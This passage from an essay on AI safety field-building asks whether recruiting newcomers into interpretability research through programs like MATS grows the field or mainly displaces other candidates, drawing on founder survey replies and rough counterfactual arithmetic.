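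Wiblin found it hard to believe that someone aged 19 or 20 could be very well suited to interpretability and badly suited to control. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental data, and that some people are talented and flexible enough to succeed almost anywhere. Tan's and Rushing's later work suggests that some researchers can switch areas, but people who tried and failed are less likely to be cited as examples on a podcast.

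Nanda's other reasons concern applicants, who he thinks judge their own suitability badly and apply to too few positions. He would be sorry to see someone who could do solid interpretability work apply only for a control position and narrowly miss out. Learning some interpretability can also help people who are struggling to enter any part of the field. But he said that teams can grow only as fast as they can hire and mentor people. His advice may therefore do more to match people to posts than to increase the number of people in AI safety.

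### A few people who matter more than the rest

The best reply to the displacement argument is that most of the value comes from founders and exceptional researchers rather than ordinary careers. A founder creates jobs instead of competing for them, and an exceptional researcher can open a line of work that employs many others. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs. That would be about 45 of its 446 fellows over four years, but fewer organisations, because founders often work together.

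If 98 of 100 entrants take posts that other candidates would have filled almost as well, and each adds a tenth of a researcher's work, together they add 9.8 researchers' worth. If the other two each found an organisation that employs 15 people, they add 30 researchers' worth, provided that neither organisation would otherwise have existed and the staff wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a funder might have given the same money to a rival, and a new organisation may hire senior people away from places where they were mentoring juniors.

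Not all founders who answered the 2024 MATS survey were as sure as Hobbhahn that their organisations depended on the program. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS, and the founder of PRISM Eval thought the same was possibly true of theirs. According to the reply about Timaeus, something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. All of them were judging their own organisations, and they had liked the program enough to answer the survey.

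They were also judging MATS rather than interpretability. Hobbhahn was already in the field when he joined, so he isn't an example of a newcomer recruited by the method. Decode Research, co-founded by a scholar from the spring 2024 extension, is a better candidate. Its tools, SAELens and Neuronpedia, exist mainly because sparse autoencoders became popular. But much of its value comes from making interpretability easier for future newcomers, so it is worth less if too many people are already choosing that method.

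Nanda's view of talent gives the method a stronger defence. If some people are brilliant at interpretability, would be mediocre at anything else, and would never have entered AI safety without it, a handful of them could justify the method even if many ordinary recruits added nothing. But all three conditions have to hold for the same person, and Thomas-Walters expects the strongest applicants to be the most likely to enter the field on their own.

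Alumni surveys are too small to settle this. If one entrant in 50 were such a person, a survey with 72 replies would include one or two on average, and would have about a one-in-four chance of including none. It would be more useful to find out what first interested each founder and leading researcher in AI safety, and to ask their funders which proposals they would have backed instead.
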